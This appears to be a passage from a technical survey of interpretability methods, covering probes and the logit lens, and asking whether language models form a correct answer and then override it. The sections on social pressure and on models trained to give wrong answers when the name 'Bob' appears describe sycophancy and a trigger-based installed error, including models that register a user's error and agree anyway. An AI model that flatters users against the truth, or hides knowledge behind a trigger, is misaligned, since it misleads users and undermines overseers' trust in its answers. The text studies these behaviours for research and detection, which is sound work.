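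An even split in the output isn't enough to show competition either. When two cells can each hold only one digit, the model divides its probability roughly evenly between the two moves, but both moves are correct and only their order is undecided.

Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards and the digit that the model was about to place on each. They changed the activation so that it represented this digit as already present in the cell's row, column and box. This changed the model's top prediction in 99% of cases, which shows that the model uses the constraints when it chooses a move. It does not show that permitted digits compete, because the intervention used the 243 row, column and box directions rather than the 729 probes for permitted digits.

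The intervention also changed at least 95% of top predictions at every layer, including the earliest, even though Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude from their probes that the representation first appears at layer 4. So a rate as high as the 99% figure is not specific to the layers where the probes work.

### Three predictors and a choice between them

In Sudoku, each cell has only one correct digit, but we don't know how strongly the model should favour each permitted digit before it finds the answer. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu et al., 2023) uses a task in which we can calculate how strongly the model should favour each hypothesis. A 12-layer transformer sees a series of inputs $x$ with noisy outputs $y$ and has to predict the next $y$. In each series, one of three fixed functions transforms the inputs, and the output is a linear function of the result.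 The model isn't told which function is in use, so the three are competing hypotheses.

The best strategy is to make a prediction $\hat{y}_j$ under each hypothesis and average the predictions:

$$\hat{y} = \eta_1 \hat{y}_1 + \eta_2 \hat{y}_2 + \eta_3 \hat{y}_3$$

The weights $\eta_j$ add up to one, and a function gets more weight the better it has predicted the earlier examples. The transformer's predictions came close to this optimum.

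Guo and colleagues trained linear regression probes for the three predictions and the three weights. The probes' error for the predictions began to fall at layer 4, and the error for the weights dropped suddenly at layer 10. This suggests that the model first computes all three predictions and then selects among them.

Averaging also complicates the evidence for the middle layers. Guo and colleagues pooled series generated with all three functions and reported one error for all three predictions. If each activation contained only the prediction for the function in use, $\hat{y}_1$ would still be present in a third of the series. If the three predictions are uncorrelated, that alone would reduce the error of a probe for $\hat{y}_1$ by about a ninth. The size of the fall in error therefore matters, as well as the layer where it starts.

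For the last layer, the study breaks the results down by prediction and by the function in use. With little noise in the data (a standard deviation of 0.1), the probes mainly recovered the prediction for the correct function. With more noise (0.5), they recovered the predictions for all three functions, which makes sense because noisier examples do less to rule out the other functions. The result with more noise is the study's clearest sign that one layer contains several predictions at once, although it comes from the last layer and not a middle one.

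Guo and colleagues conjecture that the model stops computing unlikely predictions when there is little noise, and finishes computing all three before selecting among them when there is more. The probes show that the weights become decodable around layer 10, but not that the model multiplies the predictions by those weights.

### Probes for a full set of probabilities

Belief-state experiments test whether an activation contains the probability of every hypothesis. Shai and colleagues first tested this on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A linear regression predicted the ideal observer's three probabilities from the last layer's 64 numbers with a mean squared error of only 0.0004. It worked about as well when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the probabilities among the inputs, the regression predicted roughly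 the same central point for every input, so it wasn't flexible enough to fit just any pattern.

However, Mess3 is a weak test of whether the model holds more than its next-token prediction. The probability of each token is a linear function of the ideal observer's beliefs, and Mess3 has three states and three tokens, so it may be possible to calculate the beliefs from the token probabilities. If so, a probe could recover the beliefs from the last layer, which has to contain those probabilities.

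The process with 36 belief states avoids this problem, because many of those states lead to the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the states decoded from the transformer. These closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), but matched the distances between the next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The model therefore kept distinctions that weren't necessary for predicting the next token.

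However, the regression result doesn't show that a middle layer holds the full set of hypotheses. No single layer was enough, even in the middle, so the regression needed the activations from all the layers together. A probe on the joined layers can combine pieces of information that never appear together in one activation. Later tokens may still be able to use these pieces, because attention at each layer can read earlier positions at that layer.

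Later papers explain why a linear probe is a reasonable tool for this. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which applies the idea to games of chance, notes that the probability of any future event $F$ is a weighted sum of the current beliefs $b$:

$$P(F \mid \text{history}) = b \cdot v_F$$

The vector $v_F$ contains the probability of $F$ under each hypothesis. A model that stores $b$ linearly can therefore compute the probability of any such $F$ with one more linear step. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds that two texts with nearby belief vectors must lead to similar predictions about everything that follows.

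These arguments show that storing beliefs linearly would be useful, but not that transformers have to do it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the 36-state process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also say they did not test whether their own models carry out Bayesian updating with the beliefs the probe finds.

A good fit to the ideal probabilities doesn't always mean that a model tracks several hypotheses. Jerpelea points out that, after enough tokens in one hidden state, the ideal observer becomes almost certain of that state, so only one serious hypothesis is left to decode at those tokens.

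Suppose there are two states, and the ideal observer is certain at 80% of tokens and split 60–40 at the rest. A readout that only names the favourite, always giving it a probability of 1, is wrong by 0.4 at the uncertain tokens and exactly right elsewhere. If each state is the favourite half the time, the readout has

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.2 \times 0.4^2}{0.8 \times 0.5^2 + 0.2 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.84$$

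It scores well without containing any information about how strong the second hypothesis is. To find out whether a model holds both hypotheses, we should compute the fit separately for the tokens where the ideal observer is uncertain.

### When the probe and the output disagree

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, report a case where a probe suggests that hypotheses keep competing even though the model's output seems to settle early. They studied two designs for models that reason without writing words. Coconut feeds its final hidden vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. CODI does the same, but its training also aligns some of its hidden vectors with those of a model that reasons in text. Each model took six of these steps before answering.

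Li and colleagues sampled several answers to each yes/no question and kept the questions that produced both answers. They scored every step by the smaller of the probabilities for yes and no, as in the last column of the table above. A score near 0 means one answer has nearly all the probability, and 0.5 means the two are equally likely.

Li and colleagues measured the probabilities of yes and no in two ways. For the output readout, they supplied the opening of the answer and compared the model's own probabilities for the two words. This score was low from early on. The probe's score was much higher but dropped at the last step. They conclude that the hidden vectors can keep the alternative available after the output has settled on an answer.

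A probe that learned nothing would also score highly. With equal numbers of yes and no examples, it would output 0.5 each time and get the maximum score. If the final answer becomes easier to decode at the last step, the score will fall there even if the model committed much earlier. Reports of the score therefore need to include the probe's accuracy at each step. If the probe predicts the final answer no better than chance, a high score is not evidence of competition between hypotheses.

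The paper also describes the probe in two ways. In the main text, it is a fixed procedure that places the hidden vector in a new context and reads the next-token probabilities. In the appendix, it is a logistic regression trained at each step to predict which answer the model eventually gives. Their outputs could be uncertain for different reasons. An unfamiliar context might flatten the model's probabilities, while a regression might have too little data to find a clear signal.

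Li and colleagues found that replacing a single silent step's vector with zeros changed the answer to maths problems in 10–20% of cases or more for several of the models. But zeroing a vector removes everything in it, so the result can't show that the vector contained a losing answer. The vectors also come from the last layer at successive steps, so the study is evidence about competition over the course of reasoning, not across the middle layers at one token.

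## Evidence that a correct answer is formed and then overridden

To show that a model formed a correct answer and then overrode it, a study has to find that the correct answer was ahead of the alternatives at an earlier layer on items the model ends up getting wrong. It also has to show that the earlier layer wasn't right by chance. Researchers have looked for such evidence in models misled by false examples, a chess network, models under social pressure and models trained to make mistakes. The chess results come closest to meeting this standard. In two studies of social pressure, the correct answer seems never to have been clearly ahead.

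### Classification with false examples

In 2023, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, rather than trained probes, to study how false examples mislead a model. Their prompts contained up to 40 labelled texts, followed by a new text to classify. In the misleading prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way, so positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa.

The models are old by now, and the main one, GPT-J, has six billion parameters and 28 layers. Across 14 datasets, it averaged 65.5% accuracy with correct examples and 37.4% with false ones. When the researchers removed the effect of every layer after the 16th, accuracy with false examples rose to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct examples fell only to 64.0%.

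On the same items, accuracy was 47.7% at layer 16 and 37.4% at the end, so at least 10.3% of the items were right at layer 16 and wrong at the end. The effect is less clear in two other models. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 44.6% in GPT2-XL and from 45.2% to 46.1% in GPT-NeoX, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each figure. In Llama-2-7B, however, reading the answer at layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets.

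A prediction can change from right to wrong between layers even if the model never computed the correct answer. For example, if the middle layers' predictions on a two-way task are random and the last layers always copy the false labels, accuracy falls from 50% to 0%. Evidence of overriding therefore requires the middle layers to be more accurate than chance. The 47.7% average doesn't show whether they are, because the datasets have different numbers of classes and so chance accuracy differs between them.

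Halawi and colleagues ran a relevant control. On film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", the middle layers did better than guessing despite the false examples, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the labels with "A" and "B". The middle layers were apparently using the meanings of "positive" and "negative", which the false examples had not yet outweighed. A constant preference for one label can't explain the result, because the classes were balanced and the researchers had corrected for such preferences.

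For each model they also identified "critical layers", where accuracy with false examples separates from accuracy with correct ones. They defined this as the layer where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J it falls between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It is around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, 13 to 17 in Llama-2-7B and 10 to 13 in an instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX. The two kinds of prompt start to produce different results at these layers, but a correct answer may stop being the top-ranked answer at a different layer.

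Attention causes most of the damage. Removing only GPT-J's late attention heads raised accuracy with false examples to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, whereas removing only the late MLPs raised it to 38.0%. The researchers searched for heads that attend to the labels of earlier texts in the same class as the new one. They used a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals to choose the five best, about 1% of all heads. Removing these five narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets and reduced accuracy with correct examples only slightly. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap and sometimes widened it.

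On the toy dataset, the five heads raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets of heads. This looks like the outweighed case in the three-number residual stream. The heads write a competing answer, and the model does better without them, so on some items later layers could still use the correct answer. But removing the heads leaves more than 60% of the gap, and the mechanism behind the rest is unknown.

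### Forgotten chess puzzles

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a search through possible continuations, but they mostly examined the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that has one token position for each square of the board and gives every legal move a probability.

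The researchers read the middle layers of Leela's chess network with a version of the logit lens. The ordinary lens doesn't apply because the network normalises the residual stream itself after every addition. They set the outputs of all layers after the one being read to zero and kept the normalisation steps. This needs no training and produces usable chess at every depth. The network's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 609 after the first layer, 1,670 after the 14th and 2,268 after the last.

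In a forgotten puzzle, the winning move has the highest probability at some middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues filtered about 900,000 puzzles, keeping those that were hard for a weaker network and in which the opponent's reply was largely forced. The full network also had to find the player's later moves once the first had been played. These filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the full network solved.

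In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The winning move ranked first after the 14th layer in 3,781 puzzles (44%) and after the 15th layer's attention step in 63.4%, so in most cases the last MLP displaces it from first place.

The training objective doesn't explain these mistakes. Leela's network is trained to match the moves that its search explores most often. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the network's prediction after the 14th layer matched the search's visits more closely than its final prediction did.

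The network's estimates of who will win give mixed evidence. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the winning move above the position after the move it chose. Before either move, however, it gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. This estimate comes from the last layer, after the override, so it can't show what the middle layers contained. The last layer no longer ranks the winning move first, and the low estimate suggests that its evaluation of the position largely no longer reflects the win either.

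Sandmann and colleagues used trained probes to check whether the network represents moves further ahead. The probes were bilinear, so they scored pairs of squares by combining the two squares' activations, which made them somewhat more flexible than linear probes. They predicted the player's second move from the activation at the square where the first move lands, and their accuracy reached 79% on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones.

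Probes on a network with random weights were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so training does not explain all of that difference. The second moves in these puzzles seem harder to predict from the board itself. The 79% is evidence of look-ahead only to the extent that it exceeds the random network's score. The researchers also had to give the probe the destination square of the correct first move, because the network chooses a different move on these puzzles. The probes therefore show that the winning continuation can be decoded, but not that the network preferred it at that layer.

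### Counting an answer that was right at any layer

The figure of 8,648 includes every puzzle in the filtered set where the winning move led at any middle layer. Such a count grows with the number of layers even if every layer guesses. If each of $L$ layers is right with probability $c$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is

$$P(\text{right at least once}) = 1 - (1-c)^L$$

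For a four-option question, $c$ is 0.25. If each layer's answer were an independent random guess, 10 layers would include the correct answer 94% of the time, and 32 layers would include it 99.99% of the time. Neighbouring layers usually agree, so the real inflation is smaller, but even four independent guesses would include the correct answer 68% of the time. The inflation is also smaller for a chess position with 35 legal moves, where each guess is right only 3% of the time, but 14 guesses would still include the winning move in a third of positions.

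Early layers of Leela's network tend to favor captures rather than choosing moves uniformly. The winning move is a capture in 77.9% of the forgotten puzzles, so a crude preference for captures will often pick it. One of the paper's examples is a checkmate in two moves that begins with a queen sacrifice, in which the queen captures a piece. The network gives this capture a probability of 62.9% after only one layer. The probability then drops to 18.9%, climbs back to 57.0% after the 14th layer and ends at 36.0%, just behind a pawn move at 36.1%. The first layer's output would be enough for an any-layer count to include this puzzle.

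A fair baseline applies the same count to a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 200 four-option questions incorrectly, and the correct answer was ahead at some earlier layer in 130 of them (65%). For each question, we randomly pick a control from the two wrong options the model didn't choose. If the control was ahead at some earlier layer in 110 questions (55%), the correct answer has an advantage of only 20 questions, or 10 percentage points. In chess, the control should be a losing move of the same kind as the correct move, such as another capture or check, because a random legal move would be too easy to beat.

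Choosing one layer in advance avoids the inflation, so the 3,781 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first after the 14th layer are better evidence than the full 8,648. However, the move's lead was often narrow. In the 2,068 of these puzzles where the researchers had also confirmed look-ahead, its median probability at that layer was 0.39. Some of the overrides could be near ties that a small change reversed, as in the queen sacrifice.

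Researchers may have to use the data to choose a fixed layer, because nobody knows beforehand where the answer should appear. They should then choose the layer on one set of items and do the count on another. If they use the same items for both, they will pick the layer that happened to do best on those items, and the count will again be somewhat inflated.

### Was the early answer computed?

A fixed layer can still give the correct answer for a poor reason. Suppose an early layer favours the largest city whenever a question asks for a state capital. It will be wrong about Illinois but right about Massachusetts, because Boston is both the capital and the largest city. If a later layer then switched from Boston to another city, the lens would show a correct answer being overridden, although no layer had retrieved the capital and the early answer came from a prior that happened to be right.

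Sandmann and colleagues tested this by disrupting the network's look-ahead. Earlier work had found an attention head in the 13th layer that carries information from the square where the player's second move lands to the square where the first one lands. For each of the 2,068 puzzles just mentioned, they set this one connection to zero and left the head's other 4,095 unchanged.

Cutting the connection removed the winning move from first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when all the other connections in the head were cut and 5.8% when only the strongest of the others was cut. When the researchers also cut the matching connection in a head one layer later, the figure rose to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a similar control. In these puzzles the middle-layer answer depended on a later move, which a simple preference for captures or checks can't explain.

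We can estimate how much of the forgotten set this covers from their broadest test. Among all 3,781 puzzles with the winning move on top after the 14th layer, cutting both connections removed it from the top in 32.2%, compared with 8.4% for the control. The difference is about 900 puzzles, or roughly 10% of the 8,648 in the forgotten set. The true share is probably higher, since the information can reach the first square by other routes. For the other 90%, the test doesn't show whether the network had worked out the answer or had merely favoured a forcing move.

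To find the cause of the override, the researchers measured which kinds of position each layer's preferred moves lead to. Later layers put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then steered the network by adding a fixed vector to its activations after the 14th layer to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, using a steering strength they had chosen on other puzzles.

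The 71.7% probably includes answers that steering found for the first time, as well as answers that were still present in the network. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so pushing the model towards riskier play will produce some new winning moves. The 28-point difference is better evidence that an earlier solution helps, although the forgotten puzzles may also have been closer to being solved before steering.

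With steering, the network solved 519 more of the general puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. The preference for safety is therefore useful in some positions, and it may be even more useful in ordinary games, where most positions don't contain a winning sacrifice.

### Social pressure

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, used the logit lens and activation patching, but no trained probes, to study models that agree with a user's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. At each layer they took the lens scores $l$ of the four answer letters and rescaled them:

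$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

The leading letter scores 1 and the weakest scores 0. Without the user's opinion, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, favours neither the correct nor the suggested letter in the first ten layers, then comes to favour the correct one. With the opinion, the scores start to differ from those without it around layers 16 to 19, and the suggested letter clearly leads from about layer 19.

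The paper reports that with a user's opinion in the prompt, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". The opinion changes the answer relative to another prompt. The curves therefore don't show an override in the sense used here, which is a change between layers on the same prompt, although the paper's title refers to truth being overridden. Sandmann and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as a case where late layers override a correct answer that was decodable earlier.

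The measurement isn't precise enough to rule out overrides on some questions. Rescaling turns scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and it does the same to scores of 0, 10, 20 and 30, so the rescaled scores don't show how strongly a letter leads. The published curves are also averages, so they could hide questions on which the correct letter did lead.

The patching experiment doesn't help locate the change. Wang and colleagues copied activations from prompts without the opinion into prompts with it, and sycophancy in Llama fell by 36%. But they patched layer 32, the last one, where the activation feeds directly into the output, so replacing it would change the answer regardless of where the two runs diverged.

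*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) used trained linear probes as well as the logit lens and patching. The same Llama model was given 400 questions along with false answers from three other language models. Without those answers, it had assigned the correct letter a probability above 0.8 on every question. At each layer, Kumarappan and Mujoo trained a four-way probe for the correct letter on ordinary prompts, then froze it and applied it to the prompts with false answers. At the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 18.75%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy there was 1.5% when the false answers appeared as the model's own earlier turns in the conversation.

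Kumarappan and Mujoo take the below-chance scores as a sign that the wrong answer has replaced the right one, rather than the right one just fading. This is correct, but it adds little to the fact that the model answered wrongly. The model computes its letter scores by normalising the last activation and applying a linear map. A probe for the letter learns almost the same map, so if the model outputs "B", the probe will usually give B too. Only the earlier layers can show whether the correct letter was ever ahead.

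Their main measure of how often the prompt sways the model has a related weakness. It uses another linear classifier, at layer 25, to check whether the activation is closer to the average for the wrong letter or for the correct one. The results, 75.75% for the first kind of prompt and 97.75% for the second, are close to 100% minus the last-layer probe's accuracy. The two methods agree because both detect the letter after it has largely been determined.

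The patching experiment gives more detail about timing. The researchers copied activations from ordinary prompts into prompts with the false answers, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the correct letter's lost probability returned. Patching restored none of it at layers 10 and 12, 38% at layer 14, 87% at layer 16, and about 97% from layer 18 onwards. Nearly all of the effect came from attention, with no detectable contribution from the MLPs.

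This is evidence against a late override like the one in chess. If layers 25 to 32 turned a correct answer into a wrong one, they should also do so to a correct answer that the researchers inserted at layer 20, but the inserted answer survives. The false answers in the prompt make the model's answer wrong between layers 14 and 18, and later layers mostly leave it unchanged.

The model may not have formed the correct letter before the false answers took effect. On prompts with no false answers and no lead-in to the answer, probes for the correct letter were right 33% of the time at layer 9, 41% at layer 14 and 80% by layer 19. So the letter normally becomes decodable in about the same layers where the false answers take effect, which leaves few layers in which the model could form one answer and then replace it.

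Removing the pressure after those layers doesn't uncover a correct answer either. Kumarappan and Mujoo computed the average difference between activations with and without the false answers and subtracted a multiple of it at layer 25. The probability of the suggested letter fell by 32.5 percentage points, but the correct letter's rose by only 10.5. The rest went to the other two wrong letters. If the correct answer had been intact and merely outweighed, it should have gained most of what the suggested letter lost.

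Both studies read the activation just before the answer, but the correct option may already be decodable at the line break after the list of options, as the winning option was in Wong and colleagues' experiments. A model under pressure might identify the correct text there and then fail to convert it into the correct letter. To test this, we would need to apply frozen probes at that line break, on prompts that put the suggestion before the options so that it can already have an effect there.

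Kumarappan and Mujoo describe the shift that Wang and colleagues found as late and their own as earlier. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and most of the apparent difference in depth comes from what each study measured.

| Measurement | Study | Layer (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens scores with and without the opinion start to differ | Wang and colleagues | 16–19 |
| Suggested letter becomes dominant | Wang and colleagues | about 19 |
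| Suggested letter leads in the lens, three false answers | Kumarappan and Mujoo | 17 |
| Patching goes from little effect to nearly full effect | Kumarappan and Mujoo | 14–18 |
| Suggested letter leads in the lens, one insistent user, humanities | Kumarappan and Mujoo | 27 |
| Suggested letter leads in the lens, one insistent user, calculation | Kumarappan and Mujoo | 16 |

The lens results for the main experiments fall within about two layers of each other, just past the middle of the network. The shift Wang and colleagues report looks late mainly because they also compare the full output distributions of the two prompts, which differ sharply only in the deeper layers. They place the peak of this difference near layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32 in another.

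The exception is the case of a single user who insists on a wrong answer to a humanities question, in which the average lead changes sign at layer 27. The letter is normally decodable by layer 19, so the model could have formed the correct answer and then overridden it. But the model switched to the user's answer on only 44% of these questions, so the average lead could change sign much later than the lead on any single question. Tracking each question separately would show whether the correct letter held the lead between layers 19 and 27.

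### Evidence that the model registers the user's error

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, defends the override account with a different kind of evidence, drawn from twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study mainly uses differences in means. One direction separates prompts where the user states a wrong answer from those where the user states the right one, and another separates false statements from true ones. Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much they contribute to each difference. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings, with a median of 67%.

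Removing the shared attention heads from Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help this model avoid agreeing with a user who is wrong. This is good causal evidence that something like an error signal competes with the model's tendency to agree.

The result is less informative about the cases where the model gives in, which are the cases the paper's title describes. Before the intervention, Gemma-2-2B resisted in 72% of cases. Suppose the error signal has a strength of 1 whenever the model resisted and 0 whenever it agreed. The average would then be 0.72 and the difference in means would look strong, even though the signal was absent every time the model endorsed an error. The decisive test would compare the signal on prompts where the model agreed with the user's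 error with the signal on prompts where the user was right.

The evidence that knowledge survives the removal of these heads is also uneven across models. Qwen3-8B scored 50% on the true-or-false factual test both before and after the removal. That is no better than guessing, so there was no measured knowledge for the intervention to damage.

Pandey also used the logit lens on three models to look for a signal that is stronger in the middle layers than at the end. The excess was 127% in Gemma-2-2B and 0% in Llama-3.1-70B. Pandey attributes this to larger models spreading the information over more components. It could equally mean that the middle layers of the largest model don't favour the truth any more than its output does. Hu and colleagues' results on capital city questions also suggest this, because the very large model they tested showed no reversal between its middle layers and its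 answer.

Training against sycophancy seems to preserve the error signal. In two smaller models, Pandey's additional training cut sycophancy by 93% and 46%, while probes transferred between the two tasks about as well as before. The signal can be equally decodable whether a model is often or rarely sycophantic, so its presence alone doesn't predict the answer. A monitor based on it would need to be tested on cases where the model agrees with the user.

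### Models trained to answer wrongly

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer truthfully when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". Because the researchers installed the errors themselves, they know that the model can produce the true answer in one context and has learned to give a false one in the other. Using trained linear probes rather than the logit lens, they could often decode the true answer when the output was false.

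A prior that happened to be correct is an unlikely explanation here, because the test questions were ones on which Alice and Bob disagree and were harder than the probes' training questions. But the true sum could be an intermediate step towards Bob's answer rather than a competing hypothesis that was overridden, because the simplest way to apply Bob's addition rule is to compute the true sum and then raise its first digit by one.

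An intervention could distinguish these accounts. The true sum of 23 and 34 is 57, and Bob accepts 67. Suppose we changed the activation to represent a true sum of 47. If the model derives Bob's answer from the true sum, it should now accept 57 as Bob's answer. If the true sum is only a competing answer that the model suppresses, it should still accept 67.

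## Probe capacity: when the probe is too strong or too weak

Most evidence that a model formed a correct answer and then dropped it starts with a probe that could read that answer. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned in training. Suppose we train a probe to name a state's capital from layer 5 activations, using twenty phrasings of the question for each of the fifty states. Even if those activations contain little more than which state was named, the probe can do well on new phrasings, because its training labels taught it that Illinois goes with Springfield. We would then report that the model had the right answer at layer 5 and lost it later, although only the probe had connected the state to its capital.

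A probe can also be too weak. If the model stores an answer in a form that the probe can't read, the answer will seem to be missing.

### A linear probe can fit any labels if it has enough dimensions

A linear probe has little freedom in two or three dimensions, but an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. Take $n$ activations and give each one a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1 in any way we like, for example by tossing a coin. To separate them perfectly, it is enough to find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

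$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

These are $n$ linear equations with 4,097 unknowns. They have a solution for any choice of labels if there are at most 4,097 points and the points are in general position, meaning that no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. Activations from different texts are usually in general position. With more points, some labellings are no longer linearly separable, but at 8,194 points half of all labellings still are.

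In a small study, accuracy on the training data is therefore not useful evidence. The worked example with 400 questions trains on 1,200 prompts, so in a model of this width a probe could match any assignment of letters to those prompts. Testing on held-out items detects this problem, because a probe that has only fitted noise scores at chance on them. Using more training prompts, ideally several times the number of dimensions, reduces this overfitting. So does an L2 penalty, because fitting noise usually requires large weights.

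These checks don't detect a probe that has memorised the capitals. Illinois appears in both the training and the test phrasings, so what the probe memorised in training also works on the test. Holding out whole states would prevent this, but a probe that predicts cities can't predict one that is missing from its training labels. We would need labels that different states can share, such as the letter of the correct option.

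### Control tasks and selectivity

Another approach is to measure how well the probe memorises. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They probed ELMo, an older recurrent language model, using 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences.

Their control task keeps the sentences and the tags but replaces the rule that connects them. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one tag at random, with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Bill" might become an adverb in every sentence. Nothing that the model has learned about grammar helps to predict such tags. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its tag, and it has to guess for words that never occurred in training.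 The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

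All four probes tag real parts of speech about equally well. The large MLP also learned 92.8% of the random tags, so much of its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags could come from a memorised word list. The linear probes memorised less, but 71.2% is still a lot for a probe that many researchers choose for its simplicity.

Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word was randomly assigned a rule that attached every occurrence of it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. An MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%, a selectivity of 6.6. The MLP's extra three points on the real task may reflect syntactic information that a bilinear probe can't extract, as Hewitt and Liang acknowledge, so selectivity alone shouldn't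 decide which probe to use.

The usual ways of preventing overfitting don't necessarily prevent memorisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, left the large MLP's selectivity on the tagging task at about 4. Using fewer hidden units worked better, as did the right amount of weight decay (a form of L2 penalty). Cutting the training set to a tenth or a hundredth of its size also raised selectivity for tagging, but it greatly reduced accuracy on the dependency task. A large training set therefore stops the probe from fitting noise, but it also gives a strong probe more examples from which to learn the task by itself.

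Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to extend them to sentences. They are harder to design for whole questions because the random labels have to belong to something that recurs in the test data. If we gave each of our 400 questions a random letter and held out whole questions, every probe would score about 25% on the control, however strong it was. For the capitals, we could assign each state a random city and test on new phrasings. If a probe learned the random cities as accurately as the real capitals, its accuracy would be no evidence that the model had retrieved anything. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, similarly gave random labels to pairs and triples of words when the property they probed depended on a short sequence.

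### Control scores also depend on the activations

A probe's score on a control task depends on the network as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained probes to predict random part-of-speech tags from the activations of GPT-2 and of a copy with random weights. An MLP's control accuracy was 69.6% on the trained model and 45.7% on the copy, and a logistic regression's was 48.8% and 35.8%. Probes apparently memorise better when the activations make it easier to tell words apart.

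A third method used no separate probe and instead tuned a prefix of artificial tokens until GPT-2 itself output the tag. Its selectivity was the lowest of the three, at 19.8 points. Yet judged by the copy with random weights, it learned the least by itself, getting only 13.1% of the real tags right, compared with 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag.

Control tasks still have a narrower use despite this objection. If one probe at one layer scores low on the control task, a memorised list is unlikely to explain a high score on the real task. A high control score doesn't rule out memorisation, but it doesn't prove it either.

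Comparisons between layers are less reliable, as Hewitt and Liang's own results show. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. The whole increase came from a 6-point drop in the control score, probably because words were harder to identify at the second layer. The result is a good reason to doubt that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but it doesn't show that the second layer does.

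### Would a perfect probe tell us anything?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes altogether. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations $R$ and a label $T$. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound on it:

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before we see the activations, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss. A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so on this view we should always use the best probe we can train, whether or not it "learned the task".

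The same argument leads to an awkward result. If every sentence $S$ produces different activations, a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the sentence from them and then solve the task from the sentence. No information about the label is lost or gained:

$$I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

A perfect probe would therefore measure only how much information the text contains about the label, and nothing about the network. For the question about Illinois, at every layer one perfect probe would decode Springfield and another would decode Chicago as the largest city. Both curves would be flat, so they could not show an override.

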